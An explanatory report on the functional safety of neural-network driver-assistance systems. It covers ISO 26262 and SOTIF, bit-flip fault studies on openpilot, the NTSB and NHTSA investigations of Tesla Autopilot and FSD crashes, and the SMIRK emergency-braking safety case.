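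Only four of the 73 requirements apply specifically to the lane detection sensors. The sensors and supplementary data, such as maps and satellite positioning, must support whichever fail-safe or fail-operational design the maker chooses. If different kinds of sensors back one another up, cross-checking between them must work as well as it would between identical sensors. The sensors must also report at a sufficient frequency, which the study does not specify.

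None of the four limits how far the reported line may be from the painted one. The nearest equivalent is an additional requirement that the control module detect perception failures that may affect safety. The examples include bad weather, poor lighting, skid marks, debris and "ghost markings", such as the traces of old lane lines. Becker and colleagues therefore recognized the problem, although they had excluded it from their fault analysis. They don't explain how the module should detect these failures, which is hard because software that mistakes a ghost marking for a lane line may have no other evidence of where the lane is.

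The example tests are also mostly electrical. Those for the lane sensor include short circuits, power disruptions, electromagnetic interference, temperatures below −20°F or above 130°F, and swapped signals for the left and right lines. No example covers a working sensor that reports a plausible line in the wrong place.

The main report doesn't mention neural networks. It treats lane detection as a generic function that could use cameras, radar, lidar or magnets in the road, which is normal for a concept-phase study. But cars on sale began using deep networks to help with steering during the research, and the study gives no guidance on whether a learned detector needs different evidence from a hand-written one.

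The assessment covers attackers briefly. It requires the system to follow the industry's best cybersecurity practices, the control module to be secure against unauthorized access, and the car to detect unauthorized access to its communication network. Its appendices list a "malicious intruder" among the possible causes of corrupted inputs and network errors. The requirements protect the electronics, but an attacker who alters the road surface doesn't need access to them. Cybersecurity has its own standard, ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021.

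### Where a neural network fits badly

After the concept phase, Part 6 of ISO 26262 covers software development. It follows the V model, named after the shape of its diagram. On the left side, engineers refine the requirements into an architecture, then small units, and then code. On the right side, they test the units and then the complete software against the matching descriptions from the left. An assessor should be able to trace any piece of code back to a requirement and from there to a hazard.

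*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) examines how machine learning disrupts this process, beginning with the specification. Engineers can require a component to identify pedestrians, but they can't write a complete set of rules for what a pedestrian looks like. Training images replace those rules, but they cover only some of the scenes a car will encounter. Training also doesn't verify the network, because it only fits the network to those same images.

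Partial specifications can still help. Salay and colleagues suggest that if pedestrians must be under 9 feet tall, software can reject any taller detection as false. A lane detector could also reject a lane one meter wide. Such checks catch absurd outputs, but they would miss a lane of normal width placed half a meter too far to the left.

Because the weights are unreadable, engineers also can't do an ordinary walk-through, in which an author takes colleagues through the code step by step. Even retraining on the same images can produce very different weights, so engineers can't assume that an earlier safety assessment still applies.

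Code coverage, another conventional measure, is the share of a program's statements or branches that the tests have executed. In hand-written software, an unexecuted branch often indicates an untested case. But a typical neural network performs the same operations on every image, so a test with a single photograph of an empty road can execute almost all its code and reveal very little about how it handles rain or worn paint. Salay and colleagues instead recommend specifying the training data and measuring how well the data covers that specification.

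This would also make the training data part of the safety process. If workers label tar seams as lane lines in the training images, the network may learn to follow tar seams even though its code contains no error. Part 6 focuses on the code and has no equivalent stage for collecting, labelling and checking images.

Salay and colleagues also counted how many of the standard's software techniques engineers could use on a learned component. Part 6 lists 75 techniques, and the team assessed the 34 that apply to individual software units.

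- Some work unchanged, mainly because they treat the component as a black box. An example is testing inputs at the edges of their permitted range. Fault injection also works, since engineers can break a network's connections or change its weights and observe the effect.
- Others need adapting, including walk-throughs.
- About 40%, or roughly 14 techniques, don't apply at all. One is the rule against using a variable name for more than one purpose, which is meaningless for a trained model.

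The 40% does not measure lost safety, because a naming rule counts as much toward it as fault injection. More worryingly, the techniques that the standard highly recommends and engineers can use unchanged belong mostly to the lower ASILs, so they help least where the risk is greatest. Salay and colleagues propose that the standard specify each technique's purpose, such as making software easier to understand, and accept any mature method that achieves it.

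Salay and colleagues' count assumes that conventional code connects separate learned units. In an end-to-end design, one network turns images directly into driving commands, so there are no stable units to specify and test. Salay and colleagues advise against encouraging such designs under ISO 26262. Recent openpilot models have moved toward end-to-end designs.

A follow-up report, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), adapted every Part 6 requirement for networks trained on labelled examples and proposed new requirements to fill gaps. It said that understanding of how to use machine learning safely was "still in its infancy". ISO later addressed AI in road vehicles in a separate document, ISO/PAS 8800.

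### Building safety around the network

One response to these problems is decomposition, which ISO 26262 permits. Independent elements share a safety requirement and each can have a lower grade, so the network doesn't have to meet the ASIL by itself. For example, two independent elements developed to ASIL B can together satisfy an ASIL D requirement. Alternatively, an ASIL D monitor can supervise a network developed under ordinary quality management. Becker and colleagues list decomposition, redundancy and plausibility checks among the techniques that manufacturers already use.

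Salay and colleagues likewise conclude that better training data is unlikely to make the error rate low enough for high ASILs. They recommend requiring fault tolerance. For instance, a system could use two pedestrian recognizers with different models and training sets, so that disagreement between them would reveal a possible error. Another option is a safety envelope, which limits the network to a set of actions known to be safe.

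Such measures work well when the monitor can recognize danger without knowing where the lane is. A monitor can stop a violent swerve by limiting sideways acceleration, as one of Volpe's requirements demands without giving a figure. But the limit has to be high enough for real bends. At 100 km/h, a bend with a radius of 500 m requires

a = v² ÷ r = 27.8² ÷ 500 ≈ 1.5 m/s²

Suppose the network wrongly detects this bend on a straight road. A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.6 m lane has 0.9 m to spare on each side. At 1.5 m/s², it would cross that distance in √(2 × 0.9 ÷ 1.5), or about 1.1 seconds, without exceeding the limit.

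To detect a plausible but wrong lane, the monitor needs its own information about the lane, perhaps from a map, a lidar or a second network. But two networks trained on similar images may well make the same mistake on the same worn line. Decomposition therefore works well against a wild steering command, but a Level 2 car still relies largely on an attentive driver to catch a plausible lane error.

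### When memory flips a bit

ISO 26262 covers random hardware faults. Engineers can estimate how often a chip fails, and for ASIL D the standard sets a target of less than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours of operation. Neural networks are exposed to such faults because their weights stay in the car's memory while they run. Cosmic radiation or a low supply voltage can change a stored 0 to a 1 or the reverse, an error called a bit flip. The code remains correct, but the network uses the altered weight for every later frame.

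The effect depends on which bit flips. Computers commonly store a weight as a sign, an exponent that sets its scale, and a fraction that sets its precise value. In the usual 32-bit format, flipping the last fraction bit of 0.5 changes it by about 0.00000006, while flipping the highest exponent bit changes it to about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, looked for the most dangerous flips in openpilot's driving network. They focused on flips of two bits, because standard error-correcting memory can repair one wrong bit in a memory word but not two. The network has more than 53 billion possible pairs, far too many to test. The team therefore ranked the weights by their estimated influence on the predicted path:

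importance = (gradient × weight)²

The gradient measures how strongly a small change in a weight affects the error in the path. The team flipped candidate bits one at a time in the 100 highest-ranked weights and kept the flip that most increased the chosen error, such as a path too far to the left. It then repeated the search for the second bit. Most of the selected bits were sign or exponent bits.

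The team also chose when to introduce the fault. It used STPA, as Volpe had, to identify situations in which a wrong command would be most dangerous. For example, unwanted acceleration is worst when the car is already close to a slower vehicle, and unwanted steering near a lane boundary.

The tests connected openpilot 0.8.9 to the driving simulator CARLA. The car started at 35 mph, 50 m behind another vehicle, in one of four scenarios: a curve, a vehicle ahead slowing down, a vehicle ahead stopping, or another vehicle cutting in. Each of five types of fault was tested 20 times in each scenario, for a total of 400 runs of up to 60 seconds. The table gives the percentage of runs with each outcome.

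| Fault | Unsafe following distance | Lane departure | Forward collision | Side collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Random weights, random time | 0.5% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Selected bits, random time | 31% | 68% | 21.5% | 59% |
| Selected bits, selected time | 42.25% | 76% | 24.5% | 61% |

The choice of bits mattered much more than the timing. Steering faults acted fastest, and those that steered right caused a lane departure in every run, after an average of 1.3 seconds. The method also worked on openpilot 0.10.3, which has a redesigned network and 16-bit weights. In two scenarios with acceleration faults, it produced unsafe following distances in 35% of runs and lane departures in 50%.

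These percentages describe a worst case, or an attacker who can alter memory, a scenario the team also considered. They don't measure the odds of a crash after a random bit flip. The random faults had almost no effect, but that comparison may understate the danger of random flips because it changed only sign bits, not the exponent bits that can make a weight enormous.

The fault model is also weak because ordinary error correction might repair some of the faults that Zhao and colleagues found. Error-correcting memory protects each word separately, so two bit flips defeat it only if they fall in the same word. The search, as Zhao and colleagues describe it, doesn't require the flips to share a word.

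When both bit flips fall in the same memory word, standard error-correcting memory can detect them but can't repair them. The car could then reload the weights from storage or return control to the driver, in line with Volpe's requirement to detect failures in the control module. It would have to respond in well under 1.3 seconds to stop the fastest steering faults. Zhao and colleagues left such countermeasures, and tests on real vehicles, to future work.

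## Failures without an attacker: Tesla crashes investigated in 2018 and 2024–2026

A car can steer out of its lane or miss an obstacle even when all its electronics work. Two US investigations of Tesla cars concern such failures. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated a fatal crash in 2018. It is an independent agency that determines the probable causes of accidents and can only make recommendations. NHTSA, which can require a recall, has been investigating a group of crashes in poor visibility since 2024.

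### Six seconds in Mountain View

At 9:27 a.m. on March 23, 2018, a 38-year-old software engineer was driving to work in a 2017 Tesla Model X, southbound on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California. Autopilot had been on for almost 19 minutes. It combined adaptive cruise control, set to 75 mph, with Autosteer, Tesla's lane-centering function.

The car was in the second lane from the left. The leftmost lane was about to split off toward State Route 85, and the two lanes were separated by a gore, a triangle of pavement between painted lines where nobody is supposed to drive. A concrete barrier stood at the far end of the gore, behind a crash attenuator, a metal cushion that collapses to absorb impact.

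The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from data stored in the car.

| Time before impact | Speed | Distance to attenuator | Gap to vehicle ahead | Steering wheel angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 s | 64.2 mph | 199 m | 26 m | 1.6° left |
| 5.9 s | 64.1 mph | 171 m | 25 m | 5.6° left |
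| 4.9 s | 63.1 mph | 142 m | 25 m | 0.8° left |
| 3.9 s | 61.9 mph | 114 m | None detected | 0.3° right |
| 2.9 s | 62.4 mph | 86 m | None detected | 1.1° right |
| 1.9 s | 65.3 mph | 58 m | None detected | 1.0° right |
| 0.9 s | 68.4 mph | 28 m | None detected | 3.8° left |
| 0 s | 70.8 mph | 0 m | No data | No data |

Autosteer steered the car left 5.9 seconds before the crash, and two seconds later the whole car was inside the gore. The vehicle it had been following stayed in the proper lane, so the cruise control no longer detected anything ahead and began accelerating toward 75 mph. The car hit the attenuator with 31% more kinetic energy than it had when the acceleration began. The driver did not brake or steer, and he died of his injuries that afternoon.

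The turn was gentle. The highest sideways acceleration in the once-per-second data is 0.122 g (1.2 m/s²). A safety monitor that allowed ordinary highway bends would probably have allowed this turn too.

### The worn line and the brighter one

The gore began 192 m before the attenuator, where a single solid white line split in two. The right-hand branch marked the left edge of the Tesla's lane. NTSB investigators drove through four days later at about the same time of day and found this branch worn and faded along the first half of the gore. The left-hand branch, which bordered the exit lane, was much easier to see.

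Tesla's engineers suspected that Autosteer had briefly lost its prediction of the lane line, had detected the stronger line on the far side of the gore, or both. Either error could explain the turn, because placing the left line too far to the left also shifts the car's path left.

The shape of the gore may have made the mistake harder to detect. It widened to 5.3 m at the attenuator. If it widened evenly, it was as wide as an ordinary lane about 60 m before the attenuator, with a painted line on each side and nothing between them. California's transportation department, Caltrans, painted chevrons there four months later. Tesla told investigators that chevrons would not have changed how this car's software behaved, though they might help later versions.

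The sun was also shining toward the camera, 6° to the left of the car's heading and about 26° above the horizon. Investigators found that it caused only minor glare for a person, who could still see the lines. They couldn't determine its effect on the camera and never established exactly why Autosteer turned. The NTSB concluded that the vision software had limited ability to keep the car in the correct lane.

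Tesla had released an update to that software on March 14, with changes intended to improve recognition of poor and faded lane markings. The company tried 13 times to send it to this car before the crash, but each attempt failed because of a poor wireless connection. Investigators could not say whether Tesla's later software would have prevented the crash.

### Why the car neither warned nor braked

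The Model X's forward-collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which combined data from a camera and a radar, did not react to the attenuator. NTSB found that these functions were not designed to detect an attenuator and that no federal test required them to. Tesla had designed them to detect slow, stopped and braking vehicles, and NHTSA's tests at the time used only vehicle targets, at speeds up to 45 mph.

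At 2.9 seconds before impact, the car was 86 m from the attenuator and traveling at 28 m/s. It still had room to stop, since braking at 8 m/s² would have stopped it in about 49 m. The car lacked a function that could recognize the attenuator as something to brake for.

A similar sequence of events had occurred two months earlier in Culver City, California. A vehicle ahead of a Tesla on Autopilot changed lanes to avoid a parked fire truck. The Tesla stayed in its lane, accelerated and hit the truck at 31 mph. In that case the collision warning system did detect a stationary object, but only 0.49 seconds before impact, and emergency braking did not activate. The owner's manual warned that the cruise control might not brake for a stationary vehicle after the vehicle in front moved out of the way, especially above 50 mph.

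### What the driver and the road authorities did

The driver had dealt with the same error before. His family and a friend said that Autopilot had repeatedly steered left toward the gore, and four days before the crash he texted that it had almost made him hit the median "again". The car's records contain two such events, on February 27 and March 19. The records have no GPS positions, so NTSB inferred the location from his usual route and timing. Both times his hands were on the wheel, and he steered back to the right within two seconds.

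On March 23 the car detected no hands on the wheel during the final six seconds. A strategy game was in the foreground on the driver's phone, and the phone's data use matched online play. The records don't show whether he was holding the phone. He had time to react. Stopping from 64 mph takes about 123 m with a reaction time of 2.5 seconds and braking at 8 m/s², and he was 171 m from the attenuator when the car began its turn.

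The same driver easily corrected a similar steering error on two of these three mornings but did nothing on the third. This illustrates why Becker and colleagues rated some hazards higher for an inattentive driver.

Autopilot estimated the driver's attention from torque, the turning force that a hand applies to the steering wheel. This was a poor measure because a driver can hold the wheel while looking at a phone, and a light touch may not register. When following another vehicle on a divided highway, the system waited three minutes before its first visual alert, in which time a car at 64 mph travels about 5 km. It had warned the driver earlier in the trip but not in the last 15 minutes, although he took his hands off the wheel several times for more than 10 seconds.

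Public agencies had left the barrier without a working attenuator, the cushion that absorbs the force of a crash. Eleven days before the Tesla crash, a Toyota Prius had crushed the attenuator at more than 75 mph, and the Prius driver survived. The California Highway Patrol failed to report the damage to Caltrans, whose workers discovered it eight days later. Caltrans replaced the attenuator three days after the Tesla crash. NTSB concluded that the Tesla driver would most likely have survived if the attenuator had been working.

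The location was difficult for human drivers too. Vehicles had hit the attenuator at least five times in the previous three years, and one of those crashes was fatal. Caltrans had repaired it more than twice as often as any other left-exit attenuator in the district.

### Probable cause without a broken part

The NTSB named two probable causes. Autopilot steered the car into the gore because of its limitations, and the driver failed to respond because he relied on it too much and was distracted, probably by the game. Tesla's ineffective monitoring of the driver contributed to the crash, and the damaged attenuator made his injuries worse. The agency doesn't assign legal fault.

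None of these findings identifies a malfunction of the kind that ISO 26262 covers. Emergency braking did not respond to an object that it was not designed to detect. The cruise control accelerated on an apparently clear path, and the attention monitor stayed within its three-minute limit. The attenuator was broken, but it was part of the road rather than the car.

Autosteer's turn is harder to classify. Investigators could not rule out a steering fault by inspection because of impact and fire damage. But a random fault would be unlikely to turn the car left near the same spot on three mornings. A software design error would recur, and ISO 26262 covers software that fails to meet its specification, but Tesla has not published what it required Autosteer to do at a faded line. It told drivers not to use the function where lane markings were "absent, faded, or ambiguous". The turn was therefore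 most likely a functional insufficiency.

Despite Tesla's warning to drivers, Autopilot would still operate on any road where it detected lane markings. In 2017, NTSB had asked Tesla and five other carmakers to restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for, known as their operational design domain. The other five described the steps they were taking, but Tesla did not. During the Mountain View investigation, Tesla told the agency that these limits "are not applicable for Level 2 driver assist systems" because the driver decides where to use the system.

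Tesla's position is consistent with the SAE definitions, which make the human responsible for supervision. NTSB objected that people are poor at watching a system that usually works, so misuse is foreseeable when a design depends on constant attention. The driver was inattentive in each of the four Autopilot crashes NTSB had investigated, which supports the objection. These cases can't show how often attentive drivers prevent a crash, because prevented crashes are seldom investigated.

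The board issued nine new recommendations. It asked NHTSA to do the following:

- test collision avoidance against common obstacles, including roadside safety hardware and vehicles crossing the road;
- determine whether Autopilot's limits and foreseeable misuse made it unreasonably dangerous;
- develop standards for driver monitoring with SAE International, then require monitoring that meets them in every new Level 2 car.

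The board also made recommendations about phones, including that manufacturers disable distracting functions by default in moving vehicles. It called NHTSA's oversight "misguided" because the agency waited for problems to appear before acting.

In June 2018, Tesla changed its software so that Autopilot immediately alerted a driver with no hands on the wheel if it detected an unusual lane line, or if it found neither a valid lane nor a vehicle ahead. Another new function used the cameras to find where the drivable space ended and braked hard before that point, even if it couldn't identify the obstacle. In December 2023, after a separate NHTSA investigation, Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen Autopilot's checks on driver attention.

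### Lane errors in ordinary driving

Lane errors also occur in other manufacturers' systems and on other roads. In 2018 the American Automobile Association tested Level 2 systems from Mercedes-Benz, Nissan, Tesla and Volvo. According to the NTSB, the systems performed best on open freeways, but most could not stay in their lane on curved sections.

*Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies an open dataset recorded from cars on sale and sorts lane-keeping failures into errors of perception, planning and control. In a perception error, the software gets the lane wrong, as Autosteer probably did. In a planning error, it locates the lane correctly but chooses an unsuitable path, such as one too close to the outside of a bend. In a control error, the lane and path are right, but the car doesn't follow the path.

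A control error can arise because the function has too little steering authority. Wang and colleagues propose a model that combines road geometry, speed limits and steering capability. For example, a function that can produce only 2 m/s² of sideways acceleration can follow a bend with a radius of 200 m at up to √(2 × 200) = 20 m/s, or 72 km/h. At a speed limit of 80 km/h, the car would drift toward the outside of the bend, even with perfect perception and no faulty part. Wang and colleagues also trained a model to assess whether a road is ready for lane keeping, and they expect it to be most useful in rural areas.

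Their three categories show that lane keeping fails in several ways in ordinary cars, and that better lane detection would fix only some of these failures. Without a failure rate per kilometer, the categories can't show how dangerous lane keeping is overall.

Drivers have trouble anticipating these failures because they can't see what the software has detected. Many cars display a symbol when they detect the lane, but the symbol can be wrong. *Silence Is Not Assurance* (2026) checks it by comparing the lane status that a production car reports with the confidence of an independent lane detector viewing the same road. The method also uses the car's internal network data to determine how the driver responded. If the car reports a lane, the independent detector has low confidence and the driver corrects the steering, the symbol probably overstated how well the car had detected the lane.

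The comparison is indirect because carmakers keep their perception software secret. The independent detector may perform poorly on a line that the car's own network detects easily, or the reverse. The driver's response helps distinguish a real problem from a difference between the two networks.

### Full Self-Driving in glare, fog and dust

Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is Tesla's more capable Level 2 system and also works on city streets. It has relied on cameras alone since Tesla began removing radar in 2021. On October 17, 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of how FSD performs in reduced visibility, covering about 2.4 million vehicles. Four crashes prompted the evaluation. According to CarComplaints.com's *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, a 2021 Model Y with FSD engaged struck and killed a pedestrian in one crash, and the other three involved Model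 3 cars.

On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. This is its highest level of defect investigation and often the last step before a recall, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. NHTSA explained its reasons in the two summaries that closed the preliminary evaluation and opened the engineering analysis, both titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

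The alleged defect concerns degradation detection, a function meant to recognize when glare, fog or dust has made the camera images too poor to rely on, and to warn the driver. Tesla introduced it through a software update when it began moving to cameras alone. Becker and colleagues had called in 2018 for a similar check in lane-centering systems.

Tesla has not published the function's design, but NHTSA's questions about its training data and classification thresholds indicate that at least part of it is a trained classifier. If so, one learned component determines whether camera images are clear enough for others to use, and it needs enough training examples of fog and glare to make that distinction. Setting its threshold involves the same trade-off between false alarms and missed detections as in emergency braking.

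A driver-assistance system must both detect a problem and alert the driver in time to act. Suppose a car travels at 72 km/h (20 m/s) toward a stopped vehicle that its cameras can't make out. A driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react travels 50 m before braking, and braking at 8 m/s² takes another 25 m. The alert must therefore come at least 75 m, or about 3.8 seconds, before the car would reach the vehicle. If it came one second before impact, the car would hit the vehicle before the driver began to brake.

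In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD either failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. The agency found additional similar crashes in Tesla's responses, and in each of those FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

### Nine crashes and a partial remedy

NHTSA has counted nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured. It is analyzing six more recent incidents that may be related.

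Tesla began developing an update to degradation detection on June 28, 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash itself. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, though it would not necessarily have prevented them. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

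NHTSA believes that crashes may also have been under-reported during parts of the period. Tesla told the agency that limitations in its data and labeling had prevented it from consistently identifying crashes with FSD engaged. Dividing nine crashes by 3.2 million vehicles would therefore give a misleadingly low rate. It would also ignore how far the cars had driven on FSD and how much of that driving was in poor visibility.

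No public evidence suggests that a camera or computer failed in these cars. Glare can hide a vehicle from a working camera, so the system's loss of the vehicle ahead looks like a functional insufficiency. The missing warnings are harder to classify. If Tesla's specification required an alert in the conditions of a crash, its absence could count as a malfunction under ISO 26262. If the specification allowed the system to stay silent in those conditions, the fault was in the design, since the function worked as specified.

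The distinction matters less to NHTSA than to an engineer applying the standard. US law protects the public from unreasonable risks arising from a vehicle's "design, construction, or performance". The agency can therefore find a defect in a system that worked as its programmers intended.

### The document called "Radar Saves Us"

On July 2, 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla a letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with 24 numbered requests. One concerns an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla had submitted during the preliminary evaluation. NHTSA considers the document particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of using cameras alone. The agency asked for the related test records and internal messages, and for an explanation of how the document relates to changes in degradation detection.

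The document is not public, and its title doesn't indicate what Tesla's tests found. Radar would probably help with some of these failures more than others. It can measure the distance to a moving vehicle through fog or dust, and FSD lost track of or failed to detect a vehicle ahead in several of the crashes. But the Model X in Mountain View had radar and still drove into a stationary attenuator without braking.

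NHTSA also asked why a 2024 update had changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A driver looking away from the screen could miss a silent alert. The agency asked for any studies of how the change affected drivers' ability to respond. It asked separately about changes that reduced false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes had increased missed detections.

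Tesla publicly says that FSD handles most of the driving but requires an attentive driver who intervenes when necessary, according to a Reuters account in FOX 29's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*. An attentive driver can see fog but can't see whether the cameras still detect the car ahead, and glare that a person can tolerate may be worse for a camera.

Tesla claimed in April 2025 that "direct photon-counting" had eliminated the effect of glare on its cameras. The phrase suggests that the software uses the sensor's raw light readings, which could preserve contrast that ordinary image processing discards. Using raw readings would not recover light that fog or dust blocks before it reaches the lens. NHTSA asked which cars have the feature, how Tesla tested it, and whether it would have helped in the known crashes.

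Tesla's marketing complicates its argument that drivers know their role. NHTSA listed 15 public statements and asked Tesla whether each was accurate. In one, Elon Musk replied to a video about FSD's difficulties in fog, rain and direct sunlight by writing, "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". In another, Tesla wrote that the system could drive in whiteout conditions.

Tesla's answers were due on August 12, 2026. NHTSA does not appear to have announced a recall or closed the investigation by December 2026. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described further deaths, based on partly redacted federal records. A report that Autopilot or FSD was engaged isn't enough to add these deaths to NHTSA's count, because it doesn't establish that visibility was poor or that the system caused the crash.

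## A safety case for learned emergency braking: SMIRK, SOTIF and ISO/PAS 8800

ISO 21448, published in 2022, is the standard for the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). SOTIF means the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies, such as a working camera failing to detect a vehicle in glare, and from misuse the maker could foresee.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Carmakers seldom publish theirs, but a Swedish research project published one for SMIRK, an open-source emergency-braking system that recognizes pedestrians with a neural network and runs only in a simulator. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) gives the complete argument and its test results, so outsiders can check it.

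### Known and unknown hazards

A functional insufficiency causes harm only when a feature of the driving scene exposes it. ISO 21448 calls such a feature a triggering condition. In the Mountain View crash, it was probably a worn lane line next to a brighter one.

The standard classifies scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Of the four resulting groups, the two hazardous ones matter most. Developers shrink the known hazardous group by improving the design or restricting where the function operates. They shrink the unknown hazardous group by searching for dangerous scenarios, then treating those they find in the same way. Neither group has to be empty, but the remaining risk must be acceptably small.

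In the process Borg and colleagues describe, engineers specify the function, analyze its risks and look for triggering conditions. They then test the function in known hazardous scenarios (verification) and search for unknown ones (validation). If either step leaves too much risk, they modify the function and start again.

In 2020 the Volpe center, which had produced the US lane-centering assessment, published a SOTIF study of a generic highway chauffeur, a Level 3 system that keeps and changes lanes on highways. Traces of an old lane line are a triggering condition for such a system if the camera mistakes them for the current line. Since the driver may not be watching, the maker must improve the detection, exclude roads with such traces, or make the car hand over control early enough.

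A SOTIF hazard can exist even where the ISO 26262 rating is the lowest possible. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, analyzed a Level 2 function for hands-off driving on suitable highways. If the perception software wrongly judges a road suitable, the function may switch on where the driver still needs to steer. Under ISO 26262, the team found that this hazard required only ordinary quality management. Under SOTIF, they rated the same hazard S2 for severity and C2 for controllability. Because both ratings are above zero, the developers had to assess the remaining risk.

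ISO 21448 permits several principles for deciding what risk is acceptable. One requires the function to be at least as safe as a competent human driver or the system it replaces. Another requires its benefits to outweigh any new risks. Engineers then translate the chosen principle into measurable targets for tests in simulation, on test tracks and on roads.

Such targets can require a great deal of driving. If a dangerous event occurs at an average rate of λ per kilometer, the chance of seeing none in d kilometers is e^(−λd). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ, a test without a single event must cover

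d = −ln(0.05) ÷ λ ≈ 3 ÷ λ

For a rate of one per million kilometers, that is 3 million km.

### How SMIRK decides to brake

Borg and colleagues kept SMIRK's operational design domain (ODD) very small so they could complete the argument. It covers single-lane rural asphalt roads with clear markings and open fields on either side. The car travels at up to 70 km/h in clear daylight with no other traffic. At most one pedestrian is present, either standing still or moving in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h.

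The system has a radar and one forward camera. Braking requires several steps.

1. The radar detects an object, and the software computes the time to collision. Nothing further happens unless this is below 4 seconds. At 70 km/h, a car covers 78 m in that time.
2. A neural network searches the latest camera image for a pedestrian.
3. If it finds one, a second network checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data.
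4. A set of hand-written rules rejects physically absurd results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air.
5. If the combined confidence is high enough, SMIRK brakes as hard as possible.

The detector in the second step is YOLOv5s, a widely used open-source network with about 7.5 million weights. It processes the whole image in one pass and outputs boxes around possible pedestrians, each with a confidence score. SMIRK accepts a box if its score is at least 0.448, a threshold the team chose to keep false positives below 0.1% on its development images.

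The third step is out-of-distribution monitoring, which means checking for inputs unlike those in the training data. A detector needs this check because it can assign high confidence to an object of a kind it has never seen. SMIRK uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a much smaller set of numbers and then tries to rebuild it. Having practiced only on training images, it should rebuild similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. The monitor computes the mean squared difference between the original pixels x and the rebuilt pixels x′:

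error = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

If the error exceeds 0.004, SMIRK permanently rejects the object and does not brake for it, even if later frames look normal.

When the monitor's result is uncertain, SMIRK leaves braking to the driver to avoid braking needlessly. In their hazard analysis, Borg and colleagues rated a missed pedestrian as very severe but easy to control, since the driver can still brake. They rated needless braking, or "ghost braking", as slightly less severe but almost impossible for the driver to counteract.

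### Requirements and training images

SMIRK's top-level requirement is to brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The team turned this into numerical limits for the recognition component, including the four in the results table below. The component must also locate pedestrians to within 50 cm, process at least 10 images a second, and recognize upright pedestrians whatever their pose, size or appearance.

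The images must also be relevant to the ODD, complete, balanced and accurately labelled. For example, they must include pedestrians at all distances from 10 to 100 m, and no label box may be more than 10% larger than necessary in any dimension.

The simulator generated every image. It had eight human figures: three men and three women in casual or business clothes, a boy, and a male construction worker. Each figure crossed the road from both sides at four speeds, seven angles and ten distances, and also moved along the road in both directions, giving 616 scenarios per figure. Five plain shapes, such as cones and cubes, represented objects the car should not brake for.

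The team divided both the figures and the images among three datasets. Developers trained the detector on two men, one woman and a cylinder, and tested it on another man and woman. The final verification images showed a third woman, the boy and the construction worker, none of whom had appeared in training. Engineers from a different company, who had not helped develop the model, led the verification.

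### Test results

A detection counted as correct if the predicted box overlapped the true one sufficiently. The measure is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area shared by the two boxes ÷ total area they cover

The team required at least 0.5, which two boxes of equal size reach when their overlap covers two thirds of each box. The results on the 208,884 verification images were as follows.

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With monitor |
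|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians detected within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detection rates are conservative because the team divided by all images in range, including some without a pedestrian. Among images with a pedestrian, the detection rate was 99.9% for the detector alone and 98.0% with the monitor.

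The detector alone exceeded the limit on false positives, partly because it classified pyramids as people. The monitor rejected all the shapes. Most of the remaining false positives within 80 m were detections of real but distant children with poorly fitting bounding boxes, so braking would have been correct.

The team then tested the whole system in simulated drives. SMIRK braked in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian started 15 m away and the car slowed from 11 to 3.1 m/s before impact. In the other, a pedestrian 20 m away ran toward a car traveling at 16 m/s, and the car hardly slowed. Both runs passed because the test required only that SMIRK start braking. SMIRK also braked correctly in versions of the scenarios with small random changes, and it never braked for a shape.

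### The shape of the argument

These results become a safety case through AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. Its six stages cover the scope of the argument, the safety requirements, the data, training, verification and deployment. Together they require 34 documents or other items of evidence.

Each stage has an argument pattern, drawn as a tree. At the top is a claim. Below it are the strategy for supporting the claim and the narrower claims on which it depends, and each branch ends in evidence. SMIRK's main claim is that the recognition component satisfies its safety requirements within the ODD. One branch concerns development, and its claims include these:

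- The numerical requirements are a valid interpretation of "brake if and only if". The evidence is a formal inspection of the requirements by engineers from the partner organizations.
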